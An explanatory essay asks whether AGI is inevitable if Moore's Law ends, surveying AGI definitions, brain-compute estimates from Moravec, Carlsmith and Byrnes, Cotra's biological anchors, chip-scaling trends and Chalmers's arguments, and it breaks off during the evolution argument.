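# Is AGI inevitable if Moore's Law is ending, and could engineered biological brains be another route?

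## What is the claim, and what would make AGI inevitable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a made system that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a paper of 1997, and Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind. The term caught on among computer scientists who felt that their field had settled for machines that master one task, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute gives this history in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

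Computers have grown cheaper for decades, and many people think AGI must follow once they are cheap enough. The programmer Ciro Santilli writes on his personal website, "Given enough computational power per dollar, AGI is inevitable." He adds that AGI may still never happen, because Moore's Law is ending. (Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost.) He proposes genetically modified brains living in a vat as an alternative. He imagines a brain the size of a building, designed to solve certain engineering problems, that gives hints to human operators and gets feedback from cameras and microphones attached to the operators.

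Santilli gives no figures or argument, and he is not an authority on the subject. His note is useful because he briefly states what many people assume.

### Four conditions

"Inevitable" is a much stronger word than "likely". AGI is inevitable only if all of the following hold:

1. **AGI is physically possible.** No fall in the price of steel makes a perpetual-motion machine work. If brains did something that no chip could reproduce, cheap chips would not produce AGI either.
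2. **Someone finds a method.** In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Had someone handed him a present-day data centre, he would still have lacked the learning methods and the digital text on which today's systems depend.
3. **The method is affordable.** A program that matched a human engineer, but cost more per hour than a country earns in a year, would stay on paper.
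4. **Someone builds it and nobody stops them.** OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has written that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability. If every capable developer kept to such a rule, and the rule covered AGI too, AGI could be possible, understood and cheap and still not exist.

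Cheap computation directly affects only whether AGI is affordable. It helps researchers search for a method by letting them try more ideas, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one, and it doesn't change what is physically possible. It probably also makes AGI harder to prevent, because rules are harder to enforce when more people can afford to break them. So the claim that enough computation per dollar makes AGI inevitable assumes that AGI is physically possible, that researchers will find a method, and that rules won't stop them.

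Suppose each of the four conditions had a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the ones above it held. The chance that all four held would then be 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that an outcome can be far from inevitable even when each condition it depends on is probable.

The biological route removes the need, on this list, to show that silicon can support general intelligence, because it would use brain tissue, and human brains already do. The doubts are instead about whether such tissue can live and think outside a body, and whether anyone can enlarge or improve it.

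### Ever, or soon

"Inevitable" can mean that AGI will come some day or that it will come soon. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, is known for claiming both. He holds that technological progress follows an exponential trend, his "law of accelerating returns", which makes the Singularity inevitable. He defines the Singularity as a merger of human and machine intelligence and expects it by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he has also repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will do everything any human can do. Both dates depend on the trend continuing. If progress slows, they will be wrong, though AGI might still arrive a century later.

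Others claim that AGI is inevitable without saying when. They argue that people will keep improving their technology, so AGI will arrive eventually unless brains do something that silicon cannot copy or humanity destroys itself first. On this view, even a thousand-year halt in research would only delay it. This claim is hard to refute because failure to build AGI within anyone's lifetime would not count against it. But its defenders assume that a method exists, that it will eventually become affordable, and that no ban will last forever.

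The end of Moore's Law would weaken the claim that AGI will arrive by a particular date far more than the claim that it will arrive eventually. If computation gets cheaper more slowly, AGI comes later. The end of Moore's Law would prevent AGI altogether only if the price of computation stopped falling while AGI was still too expensive, and researchers never found a method that needed less computation.

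### What counts as AGI

The answer depends on how AGI is defined, and definitions differ a lot. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and measures them with tests adapted from human psychology. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The definition deliberately excludes motor skills and economically valuable specialised know-how.

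Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties but set no single pass mark. They propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. "Human-level" could then describe a system above the median on all ten faculties, which would match at least half of those people, or one at the 99th percentile on all ten, which would match almost anyone in the sample.

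Tim Dettmers, a professor who also works at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that definitions of this kind leave out too much. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), an essay mainly about the limits of hardware, he writes that true AGI would have to include robots or other machines that do economically meaningful work in the physical world. He points out that physical work makes up the largest economic sector. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly criticizes a definition from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which requires "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" and so leaves out physical tasks such as walking.

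Older tests did include physical tasks. The "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. According to Mitchell, people dropped physical tasks from common definitions when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. It is easy to slip between these narrower meanings and the older one. An essayist at The Hinternet who had argued that AGI is impossible later admitted to starting with "any intellectual task" and drifting into writing about any task at all.

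On some definitions, AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that it arrived with the first large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which were barely articulate but could take on an open-ended range of tasks. If he is right, the end of Moore's Law comes too late to prevent AGI. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness disagrees, saying that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power on a simple query. By that standard, a machine that owed its abilities to sheer quantities of cheap computation would not qualify, however much it could do. Musser reports both views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026).

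GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched the same month, prompted that article. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on the model as the point at which AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI's launch materials made no such formal claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Much of the excitement came from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. Astra scored 99.9 percent when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7 percent under the standard conditions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said the result does not prove AGI because the environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, declared that AGI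 had arrived but did not define it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that such announcements muddy the debate, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports.

Intellectual work is the fairer test for a question about computation. Chips can supply thinking, but a robot also needs motors, sensors and practice in the world, which may not get cheaper as computing does. The intellectual definition also suits a brain in a vat, which has no body. The building-sized brain that Santilli describes does not quite fit it, though. An organ that could solve only certain engineering problems would be a very good specialist but, like Deep Blue, too narrow to count as AGI.

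### How to count computation

Researchers measure the amount of computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. They measure a machine's speed in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it does each second.

Price-performance is how much computation one dollar buys, in FLOP per dollar:

price-performance = (FLOP/s × seconds of use) ÷ (cost of the chip + cost of running it)

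A hypothetical chip does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and costs $100,000 over three years, including electricity. Three years is about 10⁸ seconds, so at full speed the chip would do about 10²³ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ per dollar. Real chips rarely run at full speed, and a later section covers their actual prices. Numbers this large are easiest to compare by their exponents. An increase of one in the exponent is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.

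AI developers pay for computation both to train a model and to run it. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the model, mostly by adjusting its internal numbers until it does its task well. Running the model takes more FLOP every time someone uses it. At the imaginary price above, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP has a one-time cost of $100 million, and running the model at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs about $3.60 an hour. An AGI could therefore be too expensive to train even if it would be cheap to run, or it could be affordable to train but cost more per hour than the people it was meant to replace.

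The same arithmetic shows how an end to falling compute prices could keep AGI unaffordable. If the only known method of making AGI took 10³⁵ FLOP, it would cost $10¹⁷ at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, hundreds of times what the world economy produces in a year. Reducing the cost to $100 billion would require price-performance to improve by a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings. That would take 40 years if it doubled every two years, or 80 if it doubled every four. If the doublings stopped permanently after the tenth, the cost would remain at about $100 trillion, which nobody would pay. This conclusion depends on the 10³⁵ figure, which is made up. If AGI required 10²⁷ FLOP instead, it would cost $1 billion today, and the end of Moore's Law would hardly matter.

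### What Moore's Law measures

People use "Moore's Law" for at least three trends: transistors per chip, cost per transistor, and computation per dollar. These trends moved together for so long that the difference seldom mattered.

Chips are built from tiny switches called transistors, and Gordon Moore's forecasts were about how many components fit on a chip. In 1965 Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, noted that the number had been doubling every year and projected that this would continue for at least another decade. He estimated that a single chip might hold 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he revised the forecast, predicting that the number would double every year until about 1980 and about every two years after that. Over ten years, the count would grow 32-fold at the slower rate, compared with about 1,000-fold at the faster one. People now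 use "Moore's Law" to mean the slower rate. No law of physics guarantees this rate, and Moore later called his 1965 projection a "wild extrapolation".

Cost per transistor was part of the idea from the beginning, since Moore was writing about the number of components at which each one costs least. But the number of transistors on a chip can grow without each one getting cheaper. If a new chip holds twice as many transistors but costs twice as much to make, the cost per transistor stays the same. Rising manufacturing costs make this more likely. The cost of chip-making tools doubles about every four years, and the cost of a whole factory has also risen exponentially.

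Computation per dollar is the trend that matters for AGI. It depends on the price of transistors, but also on how fast they switch, how many can run at once without overheating the chip, and how many the designers devote to arithmetic. Designers can raise it without cheaper transistors, for example by using shorter, less precise numbers, which need less circuitry. It can also lag while the transistor count climbs. In 2022 Huang called Moore's Law dead, and Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, disagreed. Both could have been right if they had different trends in mind. Santilli also moves from one trend to another when he starts from computational power per dollar and then worries about Moore's Law, which can end while computation per dollar keeps improving.

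A companion trend to Moore's Law, called Dennard scaling, has already ended. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out the effects of shrinking transistors in every dimension while lowering their voltage in proportion. A transistor that is 30 percent smaller in length and width takes up about half the area. Its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and its voltage each fall by 30 percent, and it can switch about 40 percent faster. Its power use is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Because power and area both halve, power density stays the same, so a chip could hold twice as many transistors and run them faster without getting hotter. This stopped working around 2005. Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage, because the threshold at which a transistor switches on does not shrink with its size, and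 more current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. Chips began to overheat, and clock speeds, which had risen for decades, levelled off at a few billion cycles per second. Transistor counts kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip.

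## How much computation does human-level intelligence need, and what does it cost?

No machine is universally accepted as AGI, so researchers estimate how much computation AGI needs from the one undisputed example of general intelligence, the human brain. These estimates, called biological anchors, are based on a brain, a lifetime of learning or the whole of evolution. Estimates of the computation needed to run a mind vary much less than estimates of the computation needed to train one.

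### Scaling up from the retina

In the early 1970s, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec found that his mainframe was far too slow for simple computer vision. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. But Moravec compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and concluded that a mind would need about 10¹² operations per second, a million times what AI researchers then had, as Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

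His better-known estimate starts with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reasons in three steps:

1. The retina reports edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each report, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or 10⁹, instructions per second.
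3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

In the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Both estimates assume that the rest of the brain computes about as much per neuron or per cubic centimetre as the retina does, which nobody has shown.

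Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ operations per second by 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have enough power to match the human brain in the 2020s. By January 2023 shops were selling a gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, that can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, as Steven Byrnes notes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). An instruction is not exactly a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. The hardware arrived roughly on time, but nobody had the software for a human-level robot.

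### Counting synapses

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. He gave the most weight to one that counts the signals passing between brain cells. Neurons fire brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which act on other neurons at junctions called synapses. The estimate is a multiplication:

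FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The low end is 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1, or 10¹³ FLOP/s. The high end is 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The synapse count comes from anatomy: roughly 100 billion neurons, with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each.

The firing rate is more contentious. Many earlier authors assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but spikes use energy, which limits the average rate. Carlsmith relies partly on a 2003 calculation by Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Lennie's estimate for the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was 0.16 spikes per second.

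The lowest figure for FLOP per spike comes from treating a spike as a single addition, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. The figure of 100 allows for complications. For example, a synapse keeps affecting the receiving cell for some milliseconds after a spike arrives, and one researcher estimated that modelling this takes 40 FLOP.

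The formula leaves out learning and the process that determines whether a neuron fires. Carlsmith finds it plausible, though not at all clear, that the same range covers these too. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is less than 10 percent. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, more than the top of his main range.

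Estimates of how much computation is enough may exceed the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder can learn from the count how many bricks are enough, but a cleverer design might use far fewer. The estimates also cover only arithmetic. A real machine must also store data and move it quickly, and a computer with plenty of FLOP/s can sit idle while it waits for memory.

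### Why the answers differ by orders of magnitude

Most of the disagreement is about how much of the brain's detail a machine has to copy. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports that their figures run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for one that tracks individual molecules.

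Byrnes argues that an exact simulation of the brain would waste most of its computation, using the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, as an example. The console generally ran at 3 megahertz, and in the 1990s ordinary 25-megahertz PCs could imitate it well enough to play its games. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful imitation struggled to run one in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, which has a thousand times the console's clock speed.

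The same problem arises within a single neuron. A simple model of when a neuron fires takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain's 100 billion neurons. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks charged atoms flowing through the cell's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁷ for the whole brain. Some deep-learning models of neurons take between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell, which would bring the total to between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹. Tim Dettmers, who doubts that AGI will happen, reached about 10²¹ in 2015 by counting computations that might take place in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals.

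Estimates also depend on how often synapse activity is counted. Carlsmith counts work at a synapse only when a spike arrives, while some simulations update every synapse a thousand times a second, even when nothing has happened there. That means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the FLOP per update.

Experiments cannot yet settle how much detail is necessary. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But according to Carlsmith, nobody had yet built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. Without such tests, some experts trust a simple model until evidence shows that it leaves out something important, while others assume that the biological detail matters until someone shows that it doesn't.

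The brain's energy use puts a rough ceiling on the computation needed to match it. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. A brain uses about 20 watts, enough for roughly 10²² erasures per second at that limit. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than this kind of argument allows, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. If he is right, a simulation of brain tissue that needs 10⁴³ FLOP/s includes far more detail than intelligence requires.

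### One gaming card

Byrnes gives a 75 percent chance that a single RTX 4090 graphics card would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed. By "human-level" he means able to do new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He assumes that people already know how to build such an AGI and have spent about three years making it efficient.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's multiplication and takes values near the bottom of each range: 10¹⁴ synapses, about 0.1 spikes per second and one FLOP per spike. He then argues for a further cut, perhaps by a factor of 100, because programmers who understood how the brain learns could write that method directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would take vastly longer to get the answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes admits that he does not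 justify the figure of 100. He treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, and the card nearly reaches it.

Memory is the weaker part of his case. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse. The card can read that much from its memory 100 times a second. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes. That is far more than the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed, but he did not change his odds. Another writer, Jacob Cannell, thinks that training an AGI would take about 1,000 such cards for memory alone.

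He worries most that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force, which might take a thousand times more computation than he expects. Forecasters on Metaculus seem to expect something similar. When he wrote, their median guess was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after the first AGI, though they were forecasting a much less demanding kind of AGI than his.

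### What an hour of thinking would cost

In early 2023, anyone could rent eight A100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, for less than $10 an hour, according to Byrnes. Each A100 can do about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with the 16-bit numbers common in AI, so eight can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵. At that price, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs about $4 an hour, and a dollar buys roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP. Rental prices have changed since then, and chips rarely run at full speed, but an error of two or three times is small compared with the 10,000-fold range in estimates of the brain's computation.

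The federal minimum wage in the United States is $7.25 an hour. An engineer who earns $150,000 for 2,000 hours of work a year gets $75 an hour. The hourly cost of a machine with the right software would depend on which estimate is correct:

| Computation needed to run a mind | Cost per hour | Compared with wages |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 4 cents | Almost free |
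| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Byrnes, Moravec) | 40 cents | Far below the minimum wage |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's best guess) | $4 | About half the minimum wage |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (top of Carlsmith's range) | $400 | About five engineers |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s (under 10 percent likely to fall short, for Carlsmith) | $4 million | Nobody would pay it |

The machine costs the same as the engineer at about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Most of Carlsmith's range lies below that, so the price of running an AGI probably wouldn't stop anyone from using it, even if chips never got cheaper. Byrnes also argues that even if hardware progress stopped forever and he had underestimated the computation tenfold, anybody could still hire an AGI as capable as von Neumann for $10 an hour.

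### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Training is a separate question. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report that used biological anchors to forecast when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" AI model. She defined this as a model whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition is based on impact, not on the range of work a system can do.

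Her smallest anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, an essay by Byrnes, gives a starting figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, based on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds). Her forecast uses a much higher figure. A 2022 summary of her report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, puts the lifetime anchor at about 10²⁷ FLOP and her final median at about 10²⁸. She raised the starting figure partly because things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the video game StarCraft II, had already used enough computation to transform the world.

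Her largest anchor is the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that each did as much computing as a tiny worm, about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, or some 300 million years, that comes to 10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP. Critics have pointed out that simulating evolution would also require simulating the animals' surroundings, which could take more computation still. But engineers can search for a good design much more efficiently than natural selection does.

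Cotra put most of her weight on three anchors between these extremes. They assume a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain for each second of experience, and they estimate how much experience it would need. That amount depends heavily on what she calls the effective horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months or years for one that has to learn long-term planning. Her short horizons run from one second to 1,000 seconds, her medium ones from there to a million seconds (about 12 days), and her long ones from there to a billion seconds (about 32 years). The genome anchor also assumes long horizons, but its model has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

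The table gives her medians and weights as Epoch AI reports them, with the cost of each at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar:

| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before her adjustments | 10²⁴ | none | $1 million |
| Lifetime, final median | 10²⁸ | 5% | $10 billion |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | $100 trillion |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | $1,000 trillion |
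| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | $30,000 trillion |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | $10¹⁹ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | $10²³ |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent probability to the possibility that all of these anchors are far too low. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so the short-horizon anchor would cost about one year of world output, and the evolution anchor about a billion years of it.

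Training may take less computation than Cotra's middle anchors imply. Byrnes points out that raising a child into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. For AI systems, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky estimated a ratio of several hundred million. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference. If somebody found a method that learned as efficiently as people do, a machine that needed little computation to run would also need little to train, but nobody has found one yet.

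### Which anchors developers have passed

Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so developers had passed the unadjusted lifetime anchor by 2022. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024, and outside estimates for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶. The Grok 4 estimate is about half of 10²⁷ and a twentieth of Cotra's final lifetime figure. The short-horizon anchor is about 200,000 times larger than that estimate, and the evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times larger. Developers often don't disclose these numbers, so someone may have trained a larger model.

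Training PaLM took more than 10²⁴ operations, a human lifetime's worth of computation, but did not produce AGI. That much computation was evidently not enough with the methods of 2022, as Cotra had expected when she adjusted the lifetime figure upwards. GPT-4, released a year later, and GPT-5 also fell well short of a well-educated adult on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. But models became much more capable as training runs grew. If the best of them are already AGI, as some people claim, or their immediate successors are, AGI will have needed far less computation than most of Cotra's anchors imply.

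The estimates for running a mind were reached earlier. The Fugaku supercomputer had passed Carlsmith's whole range by 2020, and a gaming card had almost reached Moravec's figure by 2023. Neither machine became intelligent as a result, so we cannot predict when AGI will arrive from these estimates alone.

### What Cotra assumed about prices, and how her forecast fared

According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of a million, which would take about 20 halvings, or 50 years. She also assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to some limit, and that nobody would spend more than 1 percent of the largest country's annual output on a single training run.

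The limit on hardware matters much more for the evolution anchor than for the short-horizon anchor. Starting from 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, ten halvings in the price of computation over 25 years would bring the short-horizon anchor down to about $100 billion, even with no improvement in methods. All 20 halvings would still leave the evolution anchor at $10¹⁷, about a thousand years of world output. Cotra allowed for better methods to reduce that by another factor of 100,000, to $1 trillion. Under her 1 percent rule, only a country with a $100 trillion economy could pay this, and no country's economy is that large yet.

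Overall, she gave transformative AI about an 8 percent chance of arriving before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The model's median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that most current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. It otherwise praises Cotra for seeing that developers would get better models by using more computation, predicting the current boom, and being right on most of the points where her contemporaries challenged her.

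Part of the error was that Cotra underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, according to a 2025 report card by John Crox that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes. The retrospective describes effective compute as the computation available, adjusted for how efficiently developers can use it. It rises when chips get cheaper, companies spend more or methods improve. Cotra had expected the rapid growth in training runs to slow after 2025, with spending doubling every two years from then on.

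Her anchors are harder to judge. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* called the report the most useful its author had seen, but objected that the report's estimates of training compute span more than 20 orders of magnitude and so should do little to reduce anyone's uncertainty. The range includes both an AGI that a large company could afford today and one that would still be unaffordable after another million-fold fall in the price of computation.

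## Would enough computation guarantee AGI?

Fast machines did not become intelligent on their own, so anyone who expects cheap computation to lead to AGI needs to explain why it would. The four main arguments are that brains show general intelligence is possible, that software could copy a brain, that a computer could rerun evolution, and that learning programs keep improving as they get more computation.

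### Brains already do it

The simplest argument starts from the fact that human brains exist:

1. Human brains do the full range of human intellectual work.
2. A brain is a physical object that obeys physical laws.
3. Whatever one physical object does, people can in principle build another to do.
4. So AGI is possible.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes Hans Moravec's comparison of AGI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it. The comparison is fair, but birds flew for more than 100 million years before anyone built an aeroplane. Similarly, the existence of brains doesn't establish when or how AGI could be built, how much computation it would need, or even whether a chip can support general intelligence.

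### "Absent defeaters"

The philosopher David Chalmers turned arguments of this kind into numbered premises, so that an opponent must say which premise is false. In Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI. He claims that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters", by which he means within centuries if nothing prevents it.

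A defeater is anything that stops people from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. For example, a nuclear war might destroy the necessary technology, or people might decide that such a machine would be bad and ban the research. He deliberately keeps the definition narrow. If anything that prevents AI counted as a defeater, his claim would be only that AI will come unless something prevents it, which is trivially true.

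It is unclear whether the end of Moore's Law would count as a defeater. Chalmers says in a footnote that a lack of resources could be a defeater, which keeps people from using an ability they have, or could mean that they never had the ability. On the first reading, his conclusion remains true even if computers stay too expensive forever, because "absent defeaters" already excludes that case. On the second, permanently expensive computation would make one of his premises false. The second reading is more useful for asking what effect cheap computation would have, because the first leaves that question out.

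Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck for AI was software rather than hardware, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore considered hardware trends a poor guide to when AI would arrive.

### Copying a brain

One of Chalmers's arguments would avoid the need to discover those algorithms:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
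3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

In support of the second premise, he says that a computer could imitate any machine by simulating its smallest physical parts closely enough. But even a computer that simulated physics perfectly would need to start from a description of a particular brain: which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and how each cell behaves.

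Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap set out what it would take to obtain such a description and run it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then. It requires an emulation to produce the same behaviour as the brain through the same internal causes, and illustrates this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none.

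Lack of computation is not what limits brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single current graphics chip can supply. Memory is a bigger problem, because the simulation needs one or two terabytes and the chip has 288 gigabytes. Researchers have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on large clusters of chips, but these tested what the hardware could handle, using simplified neurons and no map of a real human brain, since none existed.

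The maps and recordings so far look like this, according to Zanichelli and colleagues:

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete maps | About 50% |
| Fruit fly | Complete adult brains | Tens of thousands |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain scanned, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million, or 1% |
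| Human | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | Very small areas, in patients |

Even in that cubic millimetre of human brain, people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of about 16,000 cells.

Mapping is getting cheaper. The first worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain's 100 billion neurons would still cost $10 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. But better methods can reduce these costs, and researchers can take as long as they need because the tissue is dead.

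Recording activity is harder because the brain must be alive. No method has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole mammalian brains to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. A wiring map cannot yet replace these recordings, because it usually leaves out the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a neuron fires, and nobody can reliably work out a brain's activity from its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to activity in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the result to larger brains.

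Research on small animals gives some reason for optimism. Simulated worms now reproduce particular behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. But no model yet does well on all ten of Zanichelli and colleagues' measures. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so progress might speed up a lot if more joined. Chalmers's second premise is plausible if "before long" means centuries, but cheaper chips would do little to bring emulation closer.

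### Rerunning evolution

Chalmers's other argument begins with natural selection:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, without foresight.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

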